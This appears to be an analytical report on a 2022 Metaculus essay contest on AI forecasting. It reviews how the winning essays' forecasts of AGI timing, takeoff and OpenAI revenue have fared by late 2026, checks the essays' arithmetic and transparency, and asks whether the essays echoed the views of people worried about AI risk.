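Metaculus counts only votes from a comment's first seven days, so that old comments don't win just by having been around longer. But for a question about AI in 2030, this means readers choose the best arguments years before anyone can tell which ones were right. Metaculus also awards yearly medals for comments, but the value of each medal in its user ranking halves every year. A gold medal is worth 10 points at first and about 0.04 points after eight years, so a medal for a long-range argument adds almost nothing to the writer's ranking by the time events show that the argument was good.

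### What about paying people who are good at both?

Metaculus has one arrangement that rewards both accuracy and explanation. It hires Pro Forecasters, who write reasons for their forecasts as part of the job. According to Metaculus's FAQ, qualifying through Metaculus requires at least 75 resolved questions, forecasts in several subjects and at least a year of experience. Metaculus ranks candidates by their accuracy scores and by how readers have received their comments, so someone with excellent forecasts and no explanations is unlikely to get in.

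Entries to the 2022 contest were anonymous, whereas Pro Forecasters get the work because of their good records. Readers can't check a forecast for AI in 2040, but they know that its author has often been right about other things. Still, 75 correct judgements about elections and inflation may be little evidence of skill at forecasting AI.

In 2023 Metaculus published a series of essays by its Pro Forecasters, which the EA Forum lists as *Shared Vision: Pro Forecaster Essays on Predicting the Future Better*. As the title suggests, they were about how to forecast, so they didn't replace the AI essays. Pro Forecasters also work for Metaculus's partners, sometimes on private questions, and give them the kind of reasoning that a fortified essay was supposed to make public.

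## How have the essays' forecasts fared since 2022?

The table below lists forecasts that the winning essays made or relied on in early 2022. Only one, a revenue forecast, has resolved. The community predictions have kept changing, while the writers' own probabilities have stayed the same. The latest community values are from Metaculus in late October 2026.

| Forecast | Early 2022 | October 2026 | Resolved? |
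|---|---|---|---|
| First weakly general AI (community) | 2042 | September 2027 | No |
| First general AI (community) | 2057 | November 2030 | No |
| Wait from weakly general AI to superintelligence (community) | 13.5 months | 28.1 months | No |
| GPT models earn $1 billion before 2025 (community) | About 50% | Closed | Yes, they did |
| World output doubles within four years before it doubles within one (Erdil) | 50% | Unchanged | No |
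| Industrial phase ends within two doublings (Erdil) | 14% | Unchanged | No, open until about 2062 |
| Hard AI, Stabilized World, Ruined World (steven0461) | 21%, 16%, 14% | Unchanged | No, 2050 at the earliest |

### Forecasters now expect AGI much sooner

The 2042 median in Hobbhahn's takeoff essay came from Anthony's question about weakly general AI. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* gave that question's median as January 2026, down from October 2042 about a year earlier. The article describes two Metaculus questions about AGI, so the 2057 median almost certainly came from the other one, about general AI.

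The forecast for weakly general AI has gone back and forth:

| Date of forecast | Median | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | 30 years |
| February 2021 | 2036 | 15 years |
| Early 2022 | 2042 | 20 years |
| October 2022 | 2028 | 5 to 6 years |
| About early 2023 | January 2026 | 3 years |
| August 2025 | April 2027 | 20 months |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | 2 years |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | 10 months |

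These movements are changes of opinion and don't show whether any forecast was right. Today's forecasters have seen four more years of progress than those in 2022, so September 2027 is probably a better guess than 2042. But it is unstable. In June 2026 the Metaculus median for general AI was still February 2033, and over the next four months it moved to a date more than two years earlier.

The only outcome so far is that the question on weakly general AI remains open, which slightly favours the slower forecast. In about early 2023, forecasters gave a 50% chance of weakly general AI by January 2026. If forecasters in early 2022 had given it 10%, say, then the question was $0.9/0.5=1.8$ times as likely to still be open in January 2026 under their forecast as under the 2023 one. That is a small factor, and the question may still be open because its criteria require someone to run all four tests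 on a single system.

In late October 2026, forecasters put a quarter of the probability before 23 September, a date that had already passed. Some had probably stopped updating their forecasts. Others may have thought a system had already met the criteria but Metaculus hadn't yet confirmed it.

Forecasters now expect a slower takeoff. The median forecast for the time between weakly general AI and superintelligence was apparently 13.5 months in early 2022 and is now 28.1 months, with a quarter of the probability on more than nine years. Hobbhahn drew the line between fast and slow takeoffs at two years, so by his definition the median has moved from fast to slow. An older copy of Anthony's question page showed a median of 42.2 months, so this forecast is unstable too.

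The inconsistency that troubled Hobbhahn has nearly disappeared. We can estimate a date for superintelligence by adding the median forecast of the wait between weakly general AI and superintelligence to the median date for weakly general AI. In 2022, that estimate fell about 14 years before the median date for the harder AGI test, and it now falls about ten months before. Medians don't strictly add up, so these gaps are approximate.

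### GPT models earned their first billion early

In *Hyperbolic takeoff*, Erdil wrote that the community's median scenario was for OpenAI's GPT models to earn $1 billion from customers over four to five years. The forecast apparently came from Metaculus' *Will Robin Hanson win a bet* (2020). Hanson, the economist whose growth phases Erdil used in his other essay, had bet that GPT models would earn less than $1 billion before 2025. The question opened in August 2020, a little over four years before the bet's deadline.

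Hanson lost. OpenAI's revenue first exceeded $1 billion a year in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth*, so the company probably passed the cumulative total at least a year before the deadline. The community's Baseline score on the question was 45.4, about what someone would earn by giving the correct answer a 68% chance throughout.

A forecast near 50% can't be badly wrong on a yes-or-no question, but revenue grew far more than Erdil's reading of the forecast implied. He took it to mean about $200 million a year. Peers, in *OpenAI, Forecasts and Guesses*, puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $13 billion, or 65 times as much. Ma (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s revenue is ‘well more’ than reports*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive said in late 2025 that revenue was "well more" than that, so it may have been higher. Metaculus would have resolved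 the question the same way if the total had been $1.01 billion.

### Is r still near 3?

Erdil calculated $r$, the pace of his takeoff model, from revenue growth of $10 billion a year and investment of $100 billion.

The table below is a new calculation using Erdil's formula, not one he made himself. It keeps $B$ at 0.5 and GWP at $100 trillion. A GWP 20% larger would raise every value by about 10%. Estimates of AI investment depend heavily on what one counts, so the table covers a range of assumed values.

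| Yearly AI investment | $r$ if revenue grows by $12 billion | by $40 billion | by $80 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 3.8 | 13 | 25 |
| $200 billion | 1.3 | 4.5 | 8.9 |
| $400 billion | 0.5 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| $800 billion | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.1 |

If OpenAI's revenue was $13 billion in 2025, it grew by at most about $12 billion that year, because it already exceeded $1 billion in 2023. That is roughly the growth Erdil had assumed for the whole AI industry. But if the industry's investment has quadrupled since 2021, to $400 billion, its revenue has to grow by about $80 billion a year to keep $r$ near 3, so the rest of the industry would have had to add nearly $70 billion in 2025. I think $r$ has probably fallen below 3, unless investment was much lower than $400 billion.

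A fall in $r$ to 1.6 would not by itself contradict Erdil's forecast, because he gave $r$ about a two-thirds chance of lying between 1 and 9 in his simulation. It would lengthen his eight-month takeoff to 15 months and his three-month takeoff to about six.

It would be a bigger problem for $B$, which sets how strongly growth speeds itself up. With $B=0.5$, four times the investment should produce $4^{1.5}=8$ times the revenue growth. If it produces only four times as much, revenue growth is proportional to investment, so $B$ is zero and the model never reaches a singularity. Two years of data can't establish this, because companies build data centres years before they have collected all the revenue from them, and a building boom therefore makes both $r$ and $B$ look too low.

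Higher revenue could bring $r$ back up. Peers reports that OpenAI projects $284 billion for 2030, an average increase of $54 billion a year. That increase alone would keep $r$ near 3 if the industry's investment were about $310 billion. But Peers doubts that anyone can take such long-range projections seriously. Epoch AI found no example of a company growing from around $10 billion to $100 billion as fast as even OpenAI's earlier projection for 2028 would require.

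### How accurate were the forecasts that came due?

Hobbhahn's other essay, *How good were our AI timeline predictions so far?* (2022), also carries the contest's label on Metaculus. It studied 22 questions whose outcomes were already known, using predictions from December 2020 and January 2021. The questions covered computing power, numbers of research papers, state-of-the-art results and economic measures. According to an AI-generated abstract, Hobbhahn found "decent accuracy and calibration" and no significant shift in what forecasters expected.

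A sample this small can reveal only large errors. If forecasters are well calibrated, about half the outcomes, or 11 of the 22 here, should fall in the middle half of their forecasts. But even if the questions were independent, that count would land anywhere from 7 to 15 about 95% of the time by chance. Questions about AI from the same winter aren't independent, so the real range is wider.

Prieto tested for bias in 69 resolved questions from the AI tournament by checking where each outcome fell in the forecast distribution. If forecasters don't tend to guess too high or too low, a tenth of outcomes should fall below the 10th percentile, half below the median, and so on. He found no evidence of bias across the questions as a whole.

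The direction of the errors varied by subject, though. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of papers. They had also overestimated the economic indicators, but so slightly that it could have been chance. This breakdown is a better answer to AABoyles's question about surprise than his own count of milestones.

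Prieto was wary of concluding that AI was improving faster than expected while its effects on the world lagged behind. One measure of computing power came from a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run numerical simulations, and the number of new papers in a six-month period may depend on conference deadlines. Most of the forecasts also came due before or very soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

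Prieto concluded that Metaculus had only narrowly beaten chance. Mühlbacher and Scoblic, who worked for Metaculus, gave a more favourable account in 2023, after a critic had called its performance on yes-or-no AI questions "near chance". They reviewed all 152 resolved AI questions on the site:

| | Community prediction | Metaculus Prediction | Uninformed forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 yes-or-no questions (Brier score) | 0.207 | 0.182 | 0.25 |
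| 88 questions about quantities or dates (CRPS) | 0.096 | 0.103 | 0.172 |

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), for which lower is better, treats a forecast of a quantity as many yes-or-no forecasts, one for each possible threshold, and averages their Brier scores.

Mühlbacher and Scoblic argued that the Brier score of 0.207 was better than it looked. A forecaster who correctly gives an event a 40% chance can expect a score of 0.24, because the outcome is still uncertain. In their simulation, even perfectly calibrated forecasts with the community's probabilities scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time.

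This is a fair defence of the community's calibration but a weaker defence of its usefulness, because entering 50% on every question is an easy baseline to beat. If 30% of the events had happened, someone who knew nothing about the individual questions but entered 30% every time would have scored 0.21, almost the same as the community.

The results for quantities are stronger, and they seem to conflict with Prieto's. Part of the explanation is that he used a logarithmic score, which penalizes a near miss much more harshly than CRPS does. Suppose the answer to a question must lie between 0 and 100, a forecaster puts 99% of her probability between 40 and 50, and the answer is 52. Her CRPS is about 0.05, better than the 0.08 she would have got by spreading her probability evenly. Her logarithmic score is far worse than the even spread's, because she gave almost no probability to values near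 52. Prieto found this kind of overconfidence in the forecasts he studied. When they were too high, the outcome was more likely to fall below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th.

The typical error may also have changed over time. A July 2021 analysis that Prieto cites found weak evidence that forecasters had expected AI to progress too quickly. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found the opposite for the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts less so. Only the leaders of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd also found that his own forecasts from March 2025 had been too slow.

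His comparison covers a single period of rapid progress, in which anyone who habitually predicts rapid progress would look good. It also compares groups of forecasters in general, so it doesn't show how Metaculus users did.

### What can't anyone score yet?

Forecasting benchmarks accurately would not show that someone is right about AGI or economic growth. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores. But it points out that someone who thinks benchmarks are a poor measure of progress towards human-level AI can expect scores to rise rapidly and still expect human-level AI to take decades. It gives this as a crucial difference between Erdil and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027 and judged the Impactful Forecasting Prize. High benchmark scores therefore don't refute Erdil's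 forecast of a long wait for explosive growth.

Erdil's takeoff forecasts can't be properly tested until AI starts to change world economic growth, so for now they can only be compared with other opinions. On Metaculus, 35 forecasters expect the world economy to grow by about 7.4% a year five years after AGI, with a 25% chance of growth above 11.6%. At 7.4%, output takes almost ten years to double. The slower of the two doublings in Erdil's 50% forecast happens within four years, which requires growth of about 19% a year.

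Steven0461's percentages may never be scored. If transformative AI arrives by 2050, nobody will be able to say whether 21% was the right probability for Hard AI.

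## Did the format make the reasoning easier to check?

Most of the essays' forecasts won't resolve for years, so for now readers have to judge them by their reasoning. To make that easier, Luke Muehlhauser (2017) recommended in *Reasoning transparency*, a guide he wrote for Open Philanthropy, that writers first open with a linked summary of their main conclusions. He approved of scientists' habits of describing their methods and sharing their data, but complained that many papers say little about how confident their authors are, and that some cite an entire book for a specific claim without giving a page number. The EA Forum's topic page, also called *Reasoning transparency*, says the aim is to help readers work out how far to change their minds.

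Erdil, Hobbhahn and AABoyles all ignored the advice about summaries and gave their conclusions only near the end of their essays. Metaculus wrote summaries for them when it announced the winners, but these weren't always accurate. For example, Metaculus reported that progress on the Winograd puzzles may have fallen short of forecasters' expectations, whereas AABoyles had written that the speed of progress was unlikely to have surprised forecasters.

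Muehlhauser's advice suggests four tests for a forecast essay, and an essay that relies on a live forecasting site needs a fifth:

- Does the writer give her own probabilities?
- Can a reader redo the steps?
- Do the inputs have sources?
- Does the writer say what would change her conclusion?
- Can someone reading years later still tell what the cited forecasts were?

The table applies these tests to the text of the winning essays. The verdicts are this report's own, not Muehlhauser's or Metaculus's. The last row relies instead on Metaculus's summary of steven0461's essay, and that summary covers only the first test.

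| Essay | Own probabilities | Steps a reader can redo | Sources for inputs | What would change the conclusion | Old forecasts still readable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Hyperbolic takeoff* (Erdil) | 95%, 75%, 50% | Sudden takeoff, but not gradual | For $B$ and $r$, but not for the size of the economy | A different date for AGI | One of three |
| *Phase transitions and AGI* (Erdil) | 65%, 15%, 14%, plus three missing forecasts | All the main ones | Hanson's paper for past phases | Evidence with a Bayes factor of 6 | Bio Anchors, but not his own growth forecasts |
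| *Will transformative AI come with a bang?* (Hobbhahn) | None | The comparisons, but not how he weighed them | Metaculus forecasts, mostly without titles | Not stated | Most, but undated |
| *Are We Surprised by AI Milestones?* (AABoyles) | None | Few, since "surprise" has no fixed meaning | Links to results and questions | More surprises would mean shorter timelines | *StarCraft* and little else |
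| Futures without transformative AI (steven0461) | 21%, 16%, 14% and others | Not in the summary | Not in the summary | Not in the summary | Not in the summary |

### How far can a reader check Erdil's numbers?

In *Hyperbolic takeoff*, published on Metaculus, Erdil gave a probability distribution for every quantity in his main estimate. That is enough to check his results without a computer. The logarithm of the time to singularity is

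$$\ln t_s=-\ln r-\ln B-B\ln x(0).$$

If we fix $B$ at 0.5, this is a sum of normally distributed terms. Erdil's standard deviations are $\ln 3$ for the logarithm of $r$, 2.5 for that of the size of the economy, and $\ln 3$ for that of the share spent on AI. The standard deviation of $\ln t_s$ is therefore

$$\sqrt{(\ln 3)^2+0.25\left(2.5^2+(\ln 3)^2\right)}\approx1.75.$$

The quartiles of a normal distribution lie 0.674 standard deviations below and above its median, so each quartile here differs from the median by a factor of $e^{0.674\times1.75}\approx3.3$. With a median of 0.27 years, the quartiles are one month and ten and a half months, while Erdil reported one month and one year.

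Readers can also check his numbers against his sources. He took investment in AI to be $100 billion, but the 2021 figure he cited was $77.5 billion. He assumed that revenue would grow by $10 billion, but the 14.1% growth rate he cited implies about $7 billion. Correcting only the investment figure would raise $r$ from about 3 to 4.6. Correcting both gives 3.3, because the two roundings nearly cancel.

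The rest of the essay is harder to check. Readers can't rerun the simulations behind Erdil's 75% and 50% forecasts because he didn't say which paths he tried for $\rho$, the variable that governs how far AI can replace human researchers, or how he assumed human effort would respond. The essay also has a minor case of the problem Muehlhauser complained about in books. Erdil linked to a whole document by Ajeya Cotra for her estimate of what large models cost to develop, without saying where in it the estimate appears.

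He listed that estimate next to the figures that determine $r$. If he had said which inputs mattered, I think the LessWrong commenter who disputed the cost of GPT-3 would have checked the investment figure instead.

A reader who redoes the arithmetic in *Phase transitions and AGI* can find a small slip. Erdil wrote that a constant risk would give about a 10% chance per doubling that the industrial phase ends, and so a median of about seven further doublings. But two phases ended in 26.4 doublings, which gives a rate of 7.6% and a median of about nine. The slip doesn't affect his main argument, because his Bayes factor of 6 doesn't rely on the rounded rate. This is still the most transparent of the essays, because readers who disagree with Erdil know exactly how strong their evidence has to be.

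In his Metaculus essay on takeoff, Hobbhahn concluded that most of the forecasts were mild evidence against a fast takeoff. This is hard to use because "mild" could reasonably describe updates of quite different sizes. If the forecasts are one and a half times as likely in a world heading for a slow takeoff as in one heading for a fast one, a reader who starts at 50% for a fast takeoff should drop to 40%. If they are three times as likely, she should drop to 25%.

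His reasoning is easy to follow, though, and readers can dispute individual steps, such as his reading of the gap between the two AGI dates. But he made no forecast that they could hold him to.

### What was "the question below"?

An embedded question shows the community prediction at the time someone reads the essay. A copy of the text alone may show no prediction. Either way, the reader may not see the number the writer was discussing.

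In *Hyperbolic takeoff*, Erdil wrote that AGI arriving between 2060 and 2080 was in line with "the Metaculus community forecast on the question below", and later that the community was "quite underconfident" on another question below. Both questions are missing from a text copy of the essay. On a live page, which would show the current forecast, Erdil's second comment would read as criticism of a forecast that people made years later.

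When Erdil switched to the community's expectations about AGI, his median time to singularity rose to about one year, but he typed neither the date he used nor the question's title. In his model, with $B=0.5$, $r=3$ and a 6.7% share of output going to AI, a median of one year requires an economy about 6.6 times as large as in 2022. At one doubling every 20 years, the economy would reach that size in about 2076. The two community medians in Hobbhahn's essay, from the same contest, were 2042 and 2057, which would give about 22 and 17 months respectively. Erdil may have used another question, assumed faster growth or rounded generously, but it isn't possible to tell.

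A text copy of *Phase transitions and AGI* lacks Erdil's own forecast distributions, though he warned readers not to take their exact shape too seriously. The copy goes straight from his three questions to his explanation of the answers, where he says he lowered the distribution for 30% growth because it is a stricter condition than 10% growth.

AABoyles's essay on Metaculus is affected more, since he meant most of the embedded questions as evidence. For instance, he wrote that the predicted date for one *Montezuma's Revenge* question was two and a half years away. A reader who knows when the contest took place can work out that this meant the second half of 2024. Readers can't recover the Lego and football forecasts even roughly, because he described them only by how surprised he would be.

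A reader in 2026 can still see from his *StarCraft* example what the community believed, when, and how wrong it was, because he put the numbers in the text. He wrote that on 24 January 2019 the community expected AI's victory to be six months away.

Hobbhahn typed most of his numbers too, so readers can still argue about them. But he often left out the question's title, and readers can't tell what one 68% forecast in his section on deep learning was about. He also wrote "currently" instead of a date, which could mean any day in a contest that lasted nearly ten weeks, while forecasts about AGI were moving quickly.

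A writer could avoid all this by typing the question's title, the date, the median and the quartiles next to the embedded question. Quartiles would have helped readers check Hobbhahn's claim that the forecasts for the two AGI tests and superintelligence contradicted each other, which his medians weren't enough to prove. If he had reported that forecasters gave a 25% chance to a gap of more than four years between AGI and superintelligence, a reader would have needed only the upper quartile for the easier test. If that was earlier than 2053, a median of 2057 for the harder test would contradict the other forecasts, assuming, as Hobbhahn did, that a superintelligence would pass the harder test.

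The live number is still useful because it shows how far opinion has moved since the essay appeared. Metaculus also charts past community predictions on each question's page, so a patient reader who knows which question to open can often find an old value.

### Did the contest's rules help?

The criteria Metaculus gave its judges had little to do with how easily readers could check an essay's reasoning. Judges were to reward essays that were original, combined some of the AI tournament's forecasts into a coherent view, and showed an understanding of both forecasting and AI. Essays also had to be clear and enjoyable for non-specialists, at a level somewhere between *Scientific American* and a review article in *Science* or *Nature*. Metaculus didn't ask writers to give their own probabilities, cite sources or say what would change their conclusions. It had asked for reasoning transparency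 by name in its earlier contest on nuclear risk.

The rule that came closest to making the reasoning easier to check required at least three linked forecasts. Erdil and Hobbhahn both entered under it, but Erdil ended with three probabilities and Hobbhahn with none. The difference must come mostly from the writers. Erdil would probably have written down his equations for any audience.

Without the Metaculus forecasts, *Hyperbolic takeoff* would lose a comparison with the community's timelines but keep its model, its main estimate and its three forecasts. *Phase transitions and AGI* would lose almost nothing except a place to enter the growth forecasts. These two essays are the easiest to check, but they needed the format least. Hobbhahn and AABoyles relied most on Metaculus's forecasts. Their essays would have no subject without them, and neither writer gave any probabilities of their own.

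This is a little unfair to the format, because Hobbhahn might not have written his essay without it. He compared forecasts from about a dozen question pages and noticed that they seemed inconsistent. Metaculus said it wanted essays to help readers see how much weight to put on forecasts, and his essay did some of that by showing that the answers depended heavily on wording.

Transparency also exposes a writer's mistakes. Because Erdil described the distributions of both $B$ and $r$, readers can object that he drew them independently after using one to calculate the other. If he had only stated that takeoff would take about three months, the error would still have affected his number, but nobody could have found it. A judge who counts visible mistakes will therefore tend to favour vague essays.

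The detailed challenges to Erdil's inputs came from readers on LessWrong, where he had reposted the essays. They are the best evidence that anyone checked a winning essay closely, and they support publishing equations and sources more than they support linking to forecasting questions.

### Do written reasons change anyone's forecast?

People may not change their minds even when they can check an argument. The largest test of this on AI was probably the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The institute asked 169 people, including superforecasters and experts on particular risks, to forecast threats to humanity, explain their forecasts and try to persuade one another.

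The experts and superforecasters disagreed more about AI than about anything else, and months of discussion did little to bring their forecasts closer. At the end, the median expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

This looks discouraging for essays. The participants had months to answer objections, while an essayist gets one attempt and can't reply. They were also rewarded for persuading others, while most readers of an essay have no particular reason to work through it. But if steven0461's subgroup, where hardly anyone argued, was typical, the tournament shows less about how well arguments work than about how hard it is to get people to engage with them. There was also no comparison group of similar forecasters who saw only each other's numbers, so we can't tell whether sharing reasons had more effect than sharing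 numbers alone.

The Impactful Forecasting Prize provides some evidence in the other direction, since its written analyses changed the judge's forecasts. But he was a single reader whose job was to read each entry closely and report how much it had changed his forecast. The same effect would be worth measuring for the AI essays.

Open Philanthropy's essay contest on AI is a closer comparison in subject. According to its EA Forum entry, the contest had no word limit, though the organisers warned that essays over 5,000 words would be harder to engage with. Entrants therefore had more room than under Metaculus's limit for sources and answers to objections, which help readers check the work. But the winners were chosen for changing the judges' minds, so we can't infer from them how a typical essay affects a typical reader.

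When Open Philanthropy announced those winners, it also gave the Forecasting Research Institute $75,000 for its report on the persuasion tournament, 50% more than either first prize for an essay. Open Philanthropy called the tournament's results the best recent challenge to its views on AI, even though the superforecasters had failed to persuade the experts. One reason may be that a low forecast from a group of people with good records is hard to dismiss as one writer's opinion. Open Philanthropy hadn't specifically funded the tournament, but it had recommended $6.3 million for the institute's later research, so it already thought well of the institute's work.

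Even a measured change of mind wouldn't show that an essay had helped. Suppose an event has a 30% chance of happening and a reader starts at 50%. Her expected Brier score is

$$(0.5-0.3)^2+0.3\times0.7=0.25.$$

If an event has a 30% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 50% has an expected Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. An essay that moves her to 40% improves her score to 0.22, while one that moves her to 60% worsens it to 0.30, though both move her by ten points. A study of whether reasons help would need questions that resolve soon, with some forecasters seeing only a number and others seeing the number and the essay. It would also help to give a third group an essay of the same length with poor arguments, to test whether readers can tell the difference.

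### Did an essay move a Metaculus forecast?

There is no good evidence that any of the winning essays moved a linked forecast. Without a comparison group, their effect is unknown.

Comparing forecasts before and after the contest doesn't show whether the essays influenced them. The median date for weakly general AI moved 14 years earlier within months of the contest. One could credit AABoyles, who had suggested that surprising progress should shorten timelines, or say that forecasters ignored Erdil, who had argued that people should expect a long wait. But AI companies also released several impressive systems in those months, including DALL-E 2, and these seem a far more likely cause than an essay.

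An essay could also persuade many people without visibly moving the community prediction. Suppose 100 equally weighted forecasters have a median of 50%. If an essay convinces ten of them to move from 60% to 80%, the median stays at 50% because none of them crossed it.

Metaculus listed 78 questions for the contest and could have tested the effect by choosing 39 of them at random for essayists to write about. Comparing how the two halves moved would have removed the effect of news that shifted all AI forecasts alike. Suppose the movements within each half had a standard deviation of ten percentage points. The difference between the two averages would then have a standard error of

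$$10\sqrt{\frac{1}{39}+\frac{1}{39}}\approx2.3$$

points, so only an average effect of about 4.5 points or more would have stood out clearly from chance. Questions about AI tend to move together, and over 20 essays might not have covered all 39, so the real threshold could have been higher. Few essays on AI are likely to have moved a whole community that far.

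## Did the essays mainly repeat the views of people worried about AI risk?

There is much more evidence that the winning essays asked the same questions as people worried about AI risk than that they gave the same answers, for example that transformative AI would probably arrive around the middle of this century. A critic of the contest might claim that the essays repeated that group's beliefs, or make the milder claim that they asked its questions in its vocabulary, whatever answers they gave.

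Repeated answers mislead readers who count every forecast as new evidence. Suppose a reader thinks there is an even chance of transformative AI by 2060. She then learns of two forecasts, each three times as likely to be made if transformative AI is coming by then as if it isn't. Her odds should rise to nine to one, or 90%, if the forecasters worked independently, but only to three to one, or 75%, if one copied the other.

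Some of the contest's likely readers relied on Metaculus for dates. In October 2022, Sam and McCaffary asked users of the EA Forum and LessWrong whose views they deferred to on AI timelines, and Metaculus was among the answers in the 91 responses (*Deference on AI timelines survey results*). They also grouped people whose views seemed to depend on similar assumptions. They named one group after Open Philanthropy and left Metaculus under "everyone else", although they admitted that it arguably didn't fit there. If Metaculus forecasters had taken their dates from Open Philanthropy's reports, anyone who deferred to both was counting the same reports twice.

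### Who was the contest for?

Metaculus promised entrants an audience focused on the risks of AI. It planned to publish the winning essays on the EA Forum, with the authors' permission, and to announce the results there and on LessWrong. Relevance counted for a third of the mark, and Metaculus defined it mainly by whether an essay dealt with the likelihood, timing and impacts of transformative AI. One suggested topic came directly from an argument among AI risk researchers, and another was about AI safety.

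Metaculus also posted much of its other work on the EA Forum, which weakens the choice of forum as evidence. The forum lists Metaculus posts from March 2022 on nuclear risk in Ukraine, US-China relations, and the genetics of intelligence. That list includes none of the five winning essays, so either someone posted them without the Metaculus label or nobody posted them as planned.

It is harder to find out who made the forecasts, and there seem to be no public figures on how many of those forecasters were worried about AI risk. In February 2023 a Metaculus employee, christian (2023), in *christian's Quick takes*, invited people to take the site's first user survey in nearly three years. He posted the results that April as *Sharing Metaculus Community Survey Results*. The contest took place between that survey and the previous one. The 2023 survey was also open to people who only read forecasts,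 and people chose whether to respond, so its results can't directly describe the people behind the AI medians in early 2022.

Metaculus told entrants that its forecasters were "often inspired by altruistic causes", a vague description that could apply to someone who cares about malaria and never thinks about AI. The EA Forum's *Forecasting and estimation* page describes Metaculus's questions as mainly about geopolitics, the coronavirus pandemic and subjects of interest to effective altruists. This suggests that Metaculus forecasters and effective altruists share some interests, but people can answer a question about AI risk without being worried about it.

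The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament shows why the mix of forecasters might matter. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, 89 experts and 80 superforecasters took part. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and the experts were far more worried about AI. But many of the experts had also studied these risks professionally. The difference in meetup attendance doesn't show whether the experts were worried because of their social circle, went to meetups because they were worried, or were worried because they knew more about the risks.

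### Did Metaculus invite disagreement?

Metaculus named the contest's prize after Hubert Dreyfus, an odd choice if it wanted essays saying that powerful AI is near. Dreyfus argued that human skill depends on a practical feel for situations that programmers couldn't write down as rules, and Metaculus praised his "incisive and prescient analyses of the prospects and limits of AI".

But the name didn't affect the marks. The wording of the suggested topics is better evidence that Metaculus wanted disagreement. For instance, after asking whether more computing power would be enough, Metaculus added, "If not, why not?" A writer who expected AI to disappoint could also have chosen the topic on missing insights or the one on stalled progress in chips.

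An entrant might have thought that asking when or whether *transformative* AI would arrive was the wrong question, because AI's most important effects would come from ordinary software used by employers and governments. He would still have had to answer it, and an essay that didn't could lose marks for relevance. If a prize required 75 marks out of 100, an essay that scored 90% for relevance needed about 68% for quality, while one that scored 30% for relevance needed about 98%. The judges seem to have interpreted relevance broadly, so the real penalty may have been smaller.

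### What did the winners conclude?

To see whether the winners repeated the usual conclusions, we need a baseline from before the contest. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy circulated the Bio Anchors forecast in 2020. Its median of 2055 is a reasonable baseline for timing because many people worried about AI risk used that forecast.

But that date wasn't unusual outside the group. Zvi reports in *AI Impacts Survey* that AI researchers surveyed in 2022 gave a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2060. This meant machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, a stricter test than transformative AI. Someone who predicted 2055 could therefore have got the date from Bio Anchors, from other AI researchers or from her own work.

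People worried about AI risk disagreed about takeoff, so the essays had no single view to repeat. Some expected a fast takeoff, and others, including Paul Christiano, expected a slow one.

| Essay | Conclusion | Compared with opinion among people worried about AI risk in early 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| *Phase transitions and AGI* (Erdil) | About an 11% chance of a new growth phase by 2055, and AI progress isn't strong enough evidence to expect one within 20 years | Much later than Bio Anchors |
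| *Hyperbolic takeoff* (Erdil) | About three months from AGI to explosive growth; even odds on Christiano's test | Between the two camps on takeoff |
| *Will transformative AI come with a bang?* (Hobbhahn) | Mild evidence against a fast takeoff | Closer to Christiano's camp |
| *Are We Surprised by AI Milestones?* (AABoyles) | Progress has sometimes surprised forecasters, so society should prepare now | In agreement |
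| Futures without transformative AI (steven0461) | If it hasn't arrived by 2050, the likeliest reason is that it needs much more computing power | Compatible with any timeline |

Only *Phase transitions and AGI* clearly rejects a common conclusion, since its 11% forecast is less than a quarter of the 50% that Bio Anchors gave for the same date. The 11% comes from economic history alone, but Erdil thought the evidence from AI was too weak to raise it much.

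The essays by Hobbhahn and steven0461 are weaker evidence of dissent. Hobbhahn disagreed with one camp of people worried about AI risk and agreed with another. Metaculus summarised his finding more neutrally, saying the community was "uncertain—or perhaps inconsistent". Steven0461 assumed that transformative AI hadn't arrived by 2050 and asked why, so even someone who was 90% sure that it would arrive by then could have written the same essay.

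None of the conclusions in the table includes a probability that advanced AI will cause a disaster. Even in steven0461's Ruined World, the catastrophe happens before transformative AI can arrive. People worried about AI risk differ most from everyone else on the probability of an AI disaster, so the winners can hardly have repeated their forecast of it.

Five essays are also too few to show much about the contest as a whole. Even if 80% of the entries had repeated the usual conclusions and the judges had chosen the five winners at random, there would have been a 67% chance that at least one winning essay disagreed with them ($1-0.8^5\approx0.67$). Classifying all of the entries would be better. Metaculus displayed the accepted ones publicly, without their authors' names, so someone could have classified those at the time.

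### Even the dissenter used familiar tools

Erdil took most of his materials, including Roodman's growth model, Cotra's cost estimate and Hanson's growth phases, from people who already wrote about AI risk or the far future. He could dispute Bio Anchors so precisely in part because he had accepted the question it addressed.

That precision is useful because a reader can compare 11% with 50% and work out how much evidence it would take to get from one to the other. If Erdil had instead written that people exaggerate what AI can do, the reader couldn't have told whether he disagreed with Bio Anchors, because someone can think today's chatbots are overrated and still expect transformative AI by 2055.

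But a shared question can also hide a disagreement. Tamay Besiroglu, who worked with Erdil at Epoch AI, later criticized the idea of an "intelligence explosion". In *AGI is still 30 years away*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he compared it to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Engines did become much more powerful, but farming, transport, law and finance changed as well, and he thought the engines were only one part of the change. A contest entrant could have made this argument in 2022, but it isn't obvious which three forecasts she would have linked to.

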